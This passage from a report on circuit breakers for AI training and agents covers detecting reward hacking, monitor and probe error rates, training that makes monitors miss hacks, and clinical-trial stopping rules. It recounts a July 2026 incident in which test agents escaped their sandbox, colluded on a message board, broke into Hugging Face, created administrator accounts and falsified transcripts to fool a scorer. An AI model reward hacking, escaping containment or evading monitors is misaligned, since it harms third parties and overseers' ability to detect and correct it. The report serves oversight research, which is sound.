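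The onset of hacking varied from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues traced much of this variation to how often the shortcut appeared in successful answers relative to unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer contained the shortcut by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the two self-praise runs this ratio was 0.53 and 0.57, and hacking took more than 450 steps to become established. In the three runs with the earliest onsets it was between 0.91 and 1.09. When a shortcut tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces both. This pattern rests on only six runs, and calculating the ratio requires a clean score and a known shortcut.

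Some runs also changed much more suddenly than others. When the shortcut was a set closing phrase in health answers, all 12 threshold combinations put the onset within four steps of each other, but when it was a rigid three-part format, the onsets spread over 142 steps. That format was hard for the model to produce, and the shortcut's share took about 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%.

Reward hacking made the model worse at following instructions. It scored 31.7% on a test of this skill before training and 33.3% after training on the clean reward, but only 23.7% after learning to praise itself. But on a general test graded by another AI model, the self-praising model scored slightly higher than before training. The researchers suspect that the grader shared some of the same preferences, so a badly chosen check could have missed the damage.

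In an ordinary training run, developers see only the combined score, with no known bonus to separate out. Researchers can therefore use this rule to test whether a detector works, but it cannot trigger an automatic halt in normal use.

### Finding the onset in a training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI detectors could find the onset without the clean reward. Their own detector is an AI agent that searches the log of prompts, answers, scores and marking criteria without being told which shortcut to look for. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is and counts how often it appears. It then narrows the search to the steps where the count rises.

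They compared the agent with several others, including a simple monitor that checks three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges every step separately. The table shows the better of two versions of the agent.

| Task and shortcut | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health, set phrase | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
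| Instructions, favoured word | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and four of its six estimates fell within the reference range. The simple monitor missed half the runs and was 146 steps too early on another. Its small samples are part of the problem. When a fifth of answers contain the shortcut, three randomly chosen answers will include none of them about half the time. The shortcut is common later in the run, but a shortcut such as a friendly closing does not look suspicious until someone compares it with earlier answers.

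General-purpose coding agents detected hacking in all six runs, but one placed the onset 302 steps too early. The researchers' agent used about five cents' worth of computing per run, so cost was not an obstacle.

These results do not show how soon a breaker could act, because the detectors worked on complete logs after training had ended. An estimate that hacking began at step 482 does not mean a detector could have raised an alarm then. The agent may have needed evidence from much later in the run. When the researchers limited its number of searches, it often placed the onset near the end, where the shortcut was everywhere. A live version would have to check the growing log repeatedly, and each check could trip the breaker falsely.

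The evaluation also used only the six runs with reward hacking, so it could not measure how often the agent would halt a healthy run. Testing the agent on the two runs without hacking would have been an obvious first step.

On the health task with self-praise, another version of the agent placed the start of reward hacking within one step of the reference onset but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. That would be enough to halt training at about the right step, but not to fix the problem.

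### Predicting the onset before the run

If developers knew roughly when to expect hacking, they could check more closely around that time. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when hacking would start before training begins. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack, which is considerably later than under Wang and colleagues' rule.

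In 325 training runs on coding problems with two known loopholes, some models with a higher initial hacking rate took much longer to reach the halfway mark than models with a lower one. With the same starting model, the onset of hacking also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem, and even between repeated runs with identical settings.

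SimHack therefore simulates the whole course of training. For each problem, it stores the probability that the model will answer correctly, hack or do something else. At each simulated step it draws some answers from these probabilities and then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing habits and β adds new ones. Both depend on the answers just drawn, so a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. SimHack learns α and β from a few real runs and then repeats the simulation many times to produce a range of likely onsets.

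Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of reward hacking in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error was 11.3%, or about 23 steps if the true median is step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because onsets vary so much between runs that five give a noisy median.

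The researchers also used SimHack to find orderings of the same problems that nearly doubled the training time before hacking began. Starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones made hacking worse.

A forecast cannot trigger an automatic halt because it contains no information about what is happening in the current run. SimHack also needs a working detector to count the hacks in the runs it learns from. It could help developers decide when to schedule resource-intensive clean checks, at least for loopholes they already know how to detect.

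### Signals from inside the model

Some monitors look for changes inside the systems involved in training as well as in their scores. Wang and colleagues' survey describes one, the Cluster Separation Index, which examines the reward model. A reward model converts each answer into a set of internal numbers before scoring it. When the reward model is trained to discard irrelevant information, the numbers for ordinary answers stay close together. Answers from an over-optimised model can fall far outside that group, and the index rises when there are extreme outliers.

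The index does not require a description of the exploit, so it might catch an unfamiliar one. But an outlier is only an unusual answer, and a model might also produce one because it has learned a better way to solve a problem, just as it might move away from its starting point for a good reason.

Evaluator stress tests change an answer and check how its score changes. A tester might add headings to an answer without altering its content, then introduce factual errors without altering its layout. If the headings affect the score more than the errors do, the evaluator is rewarding appearance. Repeating the test during training can show when rising scores come mainly from features like headings. The survey lists checking for the effects of formatting and length as the method's main uses. Testers have to choose which changes to test.

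The survey also describes a signal that takes less compute to measure, a sharp drop in activity in the model's final layer. This can mean that the model has started to ignore the user's prompt and rely on a high-scoring template. The survey explains how these signals work but gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether any of them is reliable enough to halt a run.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives error rates for a probe. The probe uses representational effective theory, a method that condenses a model's internal activity into 128 numbers and learns how they change as the model writes. The researchers trained one of these numbers to serve as a hacking score.

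The researchers wanted a monitor that developers could prepare before hacking appeared. They had another AI model write about 1,000 sample answers to coding problems. Some used one of three known exploits, some considered an exploit and rejected it, and the rest were simply honest. The researchers ran these samples through GPT-OSS-20B, a model that rarely cheated, and trained the probe on its internal activity. They then applied the unchanged probe to a later version of the model that cheated on about half of the problems after reinforcement learning.

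| Answers from the later model | Total | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 278 | 278 | 100% |
| Not hacking | 275 | 14 | 5.1% |

Ten of the 14 false alarms contained reasoning about exploits, including one in which the model committed to an exploit but the answer ended before it wrote any code. But the results probably overstate the probe's accuracy, because the researchers had looked at the later model's outputs before choosing the alarm threshold, and the training samples covered all three exploits. Having no misses in 278 answers is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

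### From flagged answers to a halt

The original model hacked in about 0.25% of its answers. With hacks that rare, about 95% of the probe's flags would be false, so the share of answers flagged is a much better trigger for a halt than any single flag.

Suppose the true hacking rate jumps from 0.25% to 10%, and the probe's error rates stay the same. The share flagged then rises from 5.3% to 14.6%, which gives a divergence D of about 0.059 per answer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training runs produced 64 answers per step. If developers accept one false trip in 10,000 steps, or about 14 of these runs, γ is 640,000 answers and Lorden's formula gives

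delay ≈ ln(640,000) / 0.059 ≈ 227 answers

or between three and four steps. That would be fast enough to stop a run long before hacking took over.

The real delay would probably be longer. The 64 answers came from only four problems, so one problem that was easy to cheat on could produce a cluster of alarms, and the threshold would need to allow for this. Hacking also tends to spread gradually. But the calculation suggests that for a known exploit, a probe with these error rates would be accurate enough to use in a breaker.

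### When the monitor becomes part of training

Developers can also discourage hacking by penalising answers that a monitor flags, but training a model against a monitor can make that monitor less informative.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked for this with replay tests. They ran the same 553 saved answers through models that had trained with a monitor for 720 steps, and recorded which answers the monitor still flagged. The monitor still flagged nearly all the hacking answers when it had only adjusted the rewards. It flagged none of them when the researchers had built its score directly into the training objective. This happened with all four monitors, in three runs each.

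One of the monitors that raised no alarm still ranked hacking passages above honest ones almost perfectly, but too few hacking passages reached the old threshold. Lowering the threshold might have restored the alarm, although developers would need fresh examples of hacking to choose the new one.

In replay tests, the monitor scores text that researchers supply. These tests show whether it still recognises old hacks when a newly trained model processes them, but not whether it would catch new hacks by that model. A biography-writing experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) suggests that the difference can be large. The probe caught 68% of hacks in prepared test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

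Wong and colleagues studied three tasks with Qwen3-4B and ran each experiment ten times. The model could exploit a flaw in how a program tested its code, agree with patients' mistaken ideas about their health, or invent facts to make a biography look more detailed. The monitors were probes and AI judges. When one flagged an answer, the researchers reduced the answer's reward or left it out of training.

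On hard coding problems, the model learned to hack in all ten unmonitored runs. On an easier set, it learned to hack in 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later on average. With simple penalties from a probe or judge, most runs on the hard problems still ended in hacking, and the models performed well below those trained without the loophole. A stronger judge raised the share of problems solved after training from 12.7% to 19.4%, although the two judges had been similarly accurate beforehand.

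With these rewards, a monitor has to be right at least about 83% of the time, or hacking earns more on average than an honest attempt. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, and a flag took away 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns about 1.25 points on average, after allowing for mistaken penalties.

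Thresholds were also hard to set in advance. Wong and colleagues trained their coding probe on examples of deception from other tasks and used the same data to choose thresholds. On coding answers, the false-alarm rates differed greatly from the intended rates.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

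A second probe was far more useful because it was trained on answers from three earlier runs that had used the same exploit. It caught 92% of hacks, and 92% of its alarms were correct.

Wong and colleagues then combined lower thresholds and easier problems with other improvements. On the medical task, this reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by about one percentage point with a probe and did not fall with a judge. On the biographies, the improved judge eliminated hacking, but only 32% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 49% for models trained without the loophole. The improved probe reduced hacking on the biographies by only nine percentage points. Wong and colleagues concluded that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

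A penalty can also work with a higher rate of false alarms than a halt can. At its chosen threshold, the improved medical probe flagged 48% of harmless test answers, so a halt triggered by a single flag would have stopped training almost immediately.

None of these experiments tested a breaker, which would stop the run without changing the rewards, so the model would gain nothing from lowering its monitor score. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's first test is the closest match, because their probe was not used to train the model it caught. Developers could still weaken a breaker by restarting with new settings until a run didn't trip it, since the monitor would have missed reward hacking in some of those runs. Keeping a second judge out of training offers only limited protection. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges that were not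 used lost between 30% and 34%.

### Which signals are legible?

The table applies the four tests for a legible signal to the measurements that could trip a breaker during a run.

| Signal | Direct | Read by rule | Early | Few innocent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between proxy and clean reward | Yes | Yes | If clean scores are frequent | If the clean judge is sound |
| Share of answers with a known shortcut | Yes, for that shortcut | Yes | Yes | Depends on the shortcut |
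| AI agent's reading of the log | Partly | No | Untested in a live run | Untested |
| Cluster Separation Index | No | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
| Evaluator stress test | For surface features | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
| Probe trained on known exploits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if averaged over many answers |

The prospects for catching known exploits early are fairly good. A program can count flagged answers and halt the run when their share rises, without anyone having to interpret them. The share can also rise for innocent reasons, which are manageable when the monitor has a stable baseline, though honest answers may also contain a word that the reward favours.

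Developers who know about an exploit could instead fix the flaw that allows it, but that isn't always practical. Deng and colleagues note that training environments are becoming harder to secure as they grow more complex, and cite reports of loopholes appearing faster than developers could fix or filter them. A breaker could limit the damage from a known flaw during the correction lag.

Unknown exploits are much harder to catch. A shortcut counter can only count shortcuts that someone has already described, and a probe trained on old exploits may miss new ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives the same warning about detectors tuned to past hacks, and compares the problem to finding unknown security flaws in software.

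Ustaomeroglu and Qu found an example when they used their probe to steer the model away from hacking as it wrote. At several strengths, the steering eliminated code that used the known exploits. But in one answer, the model's code passed the tests by returning stored outputs in test order, without using the input.

The Cluster Separation Index and the log-reading agent are better suited to unknown exploits because neither needs a list of exploits to look for. The evidence is stronger for the agent, which found six shortcuts that nobody had described to it. But those shortcuts left visible patterns in the wording or layout of the answers, and the agent could compare answers from the whole run. Its alarm also depends on an AI model's judgement about whether a change in style is a hack or an improvement, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the signal be readable by a fixed rule.

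## Which failures of AI agents do give a clean signal?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run code, send messages or buy services, often for hours without supervision. Each action can leave a record, so a breaker has more evidence to check than it would with a chatbot. Some failures, such as a payment above a spending limit, show up clearly in that record, but others, such as a well-written report that is wrong, may not show up at all.

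Breakers for agents can use three kinds of trip signal. An invariant is a condition that a program can check exactly, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted actions or a limit on errors. A deviation score measures how far an agent's behaviour is from its usual pattern. A model judge is a second AI model used to assess whether the agent's actions warrant an alarm.

### Rules that a program can check

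A spending cap passes all four tests for a legible signal. The harm is the lost money itself. A program can check a payment against the cap without judgement, before the money leaves. Legitimate spending will rarely exceed the cap if it is set well above the normal level.

A high cap also lets more go wrong before the agent reaches it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, drew on 1,647 real operations by online services. The median price in every category was between half a cent and two cents. At those prices, a faulty agent could make 500 to 2,000 purchases before reaching a daily cap of $10.

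Permissions work similarly, because a program can block a forbidden action before it happens. Error counts are weaker signals, because failed tests are a normal part of debugging. In the 20 coding runs that Modgil replayed, 9% to 64% of the agent's actions produced an error, so a low limit on errors would stop agents that were doing their job.

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested a system that uses exact rules, without a language model, to compare each handoff between agents with a written contract. If the contract allows a 10% discount and the pricing agent passes on a 40% discount, Maat stops the handoff before the next agent writes the invoice. In one simulated insurance claim, it blocked a payout of €1,310 because the correct amount was €810.

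Maat includes a circuit breaker for agents that fail persistently. In a separate test, the breaker never tripped on a healthy pipeline and always tripped on an agent that Elina set up to fail chronically. Stopping the failing agent cost about 37% less than letting it run. The result is good, but the test was easy because most agents are neither perfectly healthy nor built to fail.

Maat did much worse in six simulated workflows, which covered 522 trials with planted errors. Elina first reported that Maat improved the results in all six, but a later audit found that several scoring programs had credited Maat for halts unrelated to a real error. Elina then reviewed all 94 halts by hand.

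| Reason for the halt | Number |
|---|---|
| An error that Elina had planted | 45 |
| A real error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| A case that needed a human decision | 1 |
| False alarm on correct work | 35 |

The circuit breaker contributed to 22 of the 35 false alarms. It kept its state from earlier trials, which switched later trials to the strictest level of checking, where a faulty check rejected correct work. In eight other cases, Maat treated a legitimately empty answer as missing information, such as when a patient had no allergies. When Elina counted false alarms as failed work, four of the six workflows scored lower with Maat than without it. Elina has since fixed the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet reported new live trials.

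An exact rule can therefore still be wrong, but it will be wrong in the same way every time, which makes the fault easier to find and fix.

Elina, whose company owns the software, also accepts that Maat is a poor fit for "purely semantic" failures, which no rule can express. A false explanation passes if it breaks no rule in the contract. Many cases of proxy divergence also break no rule. For example, an agent that pads its reports to please a grader can stay within its budget and permissions while the reports get worse.

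### Scores for unusual behaviour

A deviation score measures how far an agent's behaviour is from its usual pattern, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes using one in an economy where agents with different owners hire and pay each other. Two scoring programs convert an agent's behaviour into lists of numbers to calculate this distance. If both find an anomaly, the system automatically freezes the work and refers it to a panel of at least five people.

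The proposed threshold is two standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.28% of normal readings will be above it. A single scorer would therefore give about 23 false alarms in 1,000 independent checks. The probability that a healthy agent gets through 100 checks without one is

(1 − 0.0228)^100 ≈ 0.10

or only about 10%.

Requiring two scorers to agree helps a great deal if their errors are independent. The false-alarm rate per check is then

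0.0228 × 0.0228 ≈ 0.00052

or about one in 1,900 checks. But an unusual, legitimate task could raise both scores at once, just as sunlight can set off several fire detectors. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, both would exceed the threshold in about four of every 1,000 normal checks, eight times the rate for independent scorers. Ruan and Zhang have not yet measured the real rates.

Requiring both scorers to agree also makes the system miss more halts. If each scorer catches 80% of harmful behaviour and their misses are independent, the system will halt for only 64% of it.

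Acting whenever any one detector raises an alarm creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms, as does a dashboard of many measures. *Agentic Commerce Bench* gives an example in which seven detectors, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, would together send 47% of cases for review. The benchmark instead combines the detectors into one score and sets a single false-alarm limit for the final decision.

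Deviation scores can be read by an automatic rule, but they measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is, which is only an indirect sign of harm. An agent with a new assignment may look suspicious, and one that was already cheating when its baseline was recorded looks normal. In AgentCity, the check also comes after the agent has done the task but before it gets paid, so it can block payment but can't prevent damage done during the task.

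### Setting the threshold from examples

Operators can set the threshold from real examples instead of assuming a bell curve. Schirmer and colleagues published a simple way to do this for language models in July 2026. A second model, called a verifier, repeatedly estimates the probability that the output so far is safe or correct. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

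To choose the threshold, the operator collects n outputs that are known to be safe and decides what false-alarm rate, ε, is acceptable. The method then picks the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of safe examples that would set off the alarm. With 999 safe examples and an ε of 5%, up to 49 of them may do so.

The formula also sets a minimum number of safe examples. Even if none of them sets off the alarm, an ε of 5% requires at least 19, and an ε of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. A breaker that must hardly ever trip falsely therefore needs a large set of labelled examples.

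The chosen false-alarm rate applies to a whole output, however many times the monitor checks it. Under the two-sigma rule, every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. However, a 5% rate would still interrupt 50,000 of every million safe answers. That may be acceptable if an alarm stops one answer, but not if it shuts down the whole service.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are correctly labelled and exchangeable with the outputs the monitor will check in use, meaning that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. The same changes in users, tasks and software that make a baseline unreliable can break exchangeability. Training a model to raise the verifier's score can also break it, because the old examples no longer represent what the model produces.

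Even when the assumptions are met, the basic guarantee holds only on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected. A stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence, but it sets a more cautious threshold and usually needs more examples.

The method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. Whichever error rate is fixed, the other depends on how good the score is. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on a small model's answers to math problems, allowing about 30% false alarms. The monitors caught more than 90% of wrong answers when the score came from a verifier trained to check each step, but about half when it was the small model's own confidence.

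When the monitor did catch a wrong answer, it raised the alarm about halfway through, on average. Stopping a written answer then can still protect the reader, but an agent halfway through a task may already have deleted files or sent money.

### Finding the right moment to intervene

A model judge can consider things that exact rules miss, such as whether a report misrepresents its evidence. But it fails the test that a signal must be readable by rule, as did the agent that searched training logs for reward hacking.

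Judge models also have trouble timing their interventions. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), Modgil tested three of them on records of coding agents at work. Whether a judge intervened at all depended on how capable it was and how much of the record it could see, and better judging cost more.

People did not provide a reliable standard either. Three trained annotators marked the points where they would have intervened, and their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without agreement on when to intervene, researchers cannot say whether a monitor's alarm was early or late.

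The paper also tested a score that modelled an agent's "frustration". The score rose after events such as errors, was meant to fade over time, and triggered an alarm whenever it was 0.7 or higher. The alarm was on almost constantly. Modgil later found that the replay had mistakenly never let the score fade. After this was corrected, the result depended on the time between actions, as it did for the simpler fading monitor.

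| Time between actions | Runs that reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 |

In live tests with a small, fast model, the median interval was about 1.5 seconds, and at that interval the alarm is nearly constant. Modgil has since cautioned that larger models can work more slowly and that the score may never build up in shorter sessions.

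Modgil's solution was to raise an alarm only when the score crosses the threshold from below. In one live run of 32 actions, this gave one alarm instead of 25. That helps someone reading the alerts, but not a breaker, which halts the agent at the first alarm. With a second or less between actions, either version would have halted all 20 runs.

Invariants largely avoid the timing problem. The right moment to block a forbidden payment is before it goes out, and nobody has to judge how the rest of the task is going.

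### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a known software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were pursuing a test score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a main cause of the incident, and OpenAI's technical report calls the behaviour reward hacking. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they improvised.

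An outside investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after examining the agents' records. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on impossible tasks, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

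The break-in did not raise the score. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct string by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. A breaker that monitored only the test score would not have detected the attack.

Other signals did reach people, some of them weeks earlier. The table combines OpenAI's two accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

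| Date | Signal | Who read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An internal OpenAI team | The leaders of the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| June 27 | Security tool's alert about suspicious network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Monitoring alert after an internal service failed | OpenAI's incident responders | Took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses; tests resumed on July 7 |
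| Week of July 13 | Anomaly detection, with a language model sorting the alerts | Hugging Face's staff | Removed the intruder and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Security tool's alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI's security staff | Investigated and began stopping the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the June 27 alert, which came two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Staff correctly identified the source but decided they did not need to stop it. Suspicious network activity is easy to attribute to innocent causes during a hacking test, so the alert was a weak signal in that respect. An automatic halt would have stopped the agents, but the same rule might also have interrupted many tests that were working as intended.

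The July 5 alert was harder to dismiss. The responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later, without understanding that the agents had been cooperating. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. The weak point was the reset. A reactor operator who exceeds a safety limit must find the cause before restarting, but OpenAI resumed its tests before it had found the cause.

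Exact rules could have provided better signals for triggering a halt. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. A program can check for such accounts without making a judgement call, and there is almost no legitimate reason for a model under test to create one. Whether an alarm would have come early enough depends on when the first account appeared and whether the agents could have hidden it.

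Such a rule catches reward hacking only when the agent also breaks into something. According to OpenAI, most cheating is much simpler, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. It adds that developers sometimes want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts.

A model judge might have caught the attack earlier. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, for a monitoring system it had expanded in response. The estimate also does not show how often these monitors would interrupt harmless tests.

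Monitors also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer. The agents showed little tendency to alter their written reasoning, which is partly why a monitor that reads it might have worked.

OpenAI's system now pages staff at any hour after a severe alert, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Hugging Face, where the intruder had spread through several systems over a weekend, now pages a responder within minutes.

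The 30-minute rule makes a halt the default when staff are unsure. It might not have stopped the tests on June 27, when staff had an explanation for the alert that they thought was good enough.

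## Can a trip signal be built where none arises?

Several of the failures described so far left no sign of harm in the readings people were watching. Medicine has the same problem when a drug kills patients who were already likely to die. To deal with it, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a control group that gets an inactive placebo, then compare the two groups. A flu epidemic or a heatwave affects both groups about equally, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the drug.

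That difference can serve as a trip signal. Nobody needs to know the normal death rate in advance, and the signal still works when that rate drifts.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have many extra, early heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. Doctors widely believed that suppressing these beats would save lives, so in the 1980s they began prescribing two drugs that do this, encainide and flecainide. The target was survival, and the proxy was a regular heartbeat.

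An individual doctor had little chance of noticing a problem. The patients' heart recordings improved, and when a patient died, the earlier heart attack was an obvious explanation. At the death rates researchers later measured, a doctor with 50 such patients would lose about four of them over ten months on the drugs, compared with one or two without the drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test whether the drugs prevented deaths. DeMets and Friedman describe its design in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs, the third being moricizine. Only those whose early beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already done well on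 the proxy.

The investigators planned to include 4,400 patients and to test statistically only for a benefit. Before any results arrived, an independent monitoring board added a boundary for harm, which it called advisory because its members did not want to be bound by it.

In September 1988, the board reviewed results for 1,147 patients in two groups labelled only X and Y. One group had 3 sudden deaths and the other had 19. These 22 deaths were about 5% of the number the investigators expected in the whole trial, so the board made no recommendation and did not ask which group was which. In January 1989, the centre that compiled the data warned that the gap had grown. The board learned the groups' identities on March 2 and asked staff to check the treatment codes and look for unreported deaths. In mid-April it confirmed that the results had crossed the boundary and recommended stopping encainide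 and flecainide.

The investigators published these figures in *Preliminary report* (1989):

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Non-fatal problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so counting them would not have revealed the danger. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the news came out.

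An automatic halt would have stopped the trial seven months earlier, because the 3 and 19 deaths reported in September crossed the boundary. However, late reports changed the September count to 10 and 22, which did not cross it. DeMets and Friedman argue that stopping on evidence that then weakened would have put the board in a very awkward position. If the result had not been convincing, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs. But while the trial continued, at least 11 more patients on the drugs died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest before April.

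Medical boards still treat such boundaries as guidance. DeMets, Pocock and Julian write in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* that the decision to stop also depends on the disease, the treatment and other circumstances.

### Looking at the results more than once

The board met repeatedly, and each look at the data was another opportunity for an alarming difference to appear by chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false positive, a difference that seems real but is due to chance. Course material from the University of Washington shows that one interim look and one final look raise this risk to 8.3%. With ten looks it is nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring the overall risk back to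 5%.

A stopping boundary sets how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial at each planned look. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict early on and relaxes as data accumulate. The table shows how large a difference must be, in standard errors, to stop a trial with five equally spaced looks and a 5% overall risk of a false positive. A standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

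| Share of the data collected | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Constant boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 40% | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 60% | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| 80% | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 100% | 2.04 | 2.41 |

A single look at the end would require 1.96, so a trial that runs its full course loses very little by using the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The strict early thresholds help prevent researchers from announcing a benefit too soon, but they can be dangerous when the treatment is harmful. For two groups of equal size, dividing the difference in deaths by the square root of the total gives the approximate number of standard errors. For the 33 and 9 events in CAST, that is

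(33 − 9) / √42 ≈ 3.7

The CAST board stopped the two drugs after about 15% of the expected events. Under an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the trial would have continued, because stopping at that point would have required a z-score above 4.56. CAST's boundary for harm was evidently less strict, and DeMets and Friedman note that stopping for harm and stopping for benefit need not require equally strong evidence.

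Online services receive data continuously and may want to check it every second. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced a test that allows this. If there is no real difference, the chance that the test ever gives a false positive stays below the chosen limit, however often anyone checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. An ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while the always-valid test kept the false positive rate below 5%.

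Always-valid tests need more data than tests that look at the data only once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) develops them for Netflix, to estimate, for example, what share of videos start within a given time. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, its formulas give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points for a single look and 2.8 points for continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring needs about four times as many observations to reach 1.4 points.

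### How many people a comparison needs

The size of the groups determines how small a harm the comparison can detect. Let δ be the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n). A test with a 5% risk of a false positive requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

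δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

and therefore

n ≈ 16/δ²

| Difference (δ) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |

For rates, the same rule gives a sample size per group of 16 × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the difference between the rates, where p(1 − p) is averaged over the two groups. The rates in CAST, 7.7% and 3.0%, differed so much that about 360 patients per group would have been enough for a single look.

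Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a new chatbot doubles the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the comparison needs about 240,000 graded answers from each version. At 1,000 graded answers a day, split between the two, that takes 480 days. The cumulative sum described earlier took about 67 days, but only because it assumed a known, constant normal rate.

### Automatic halts in online experiments

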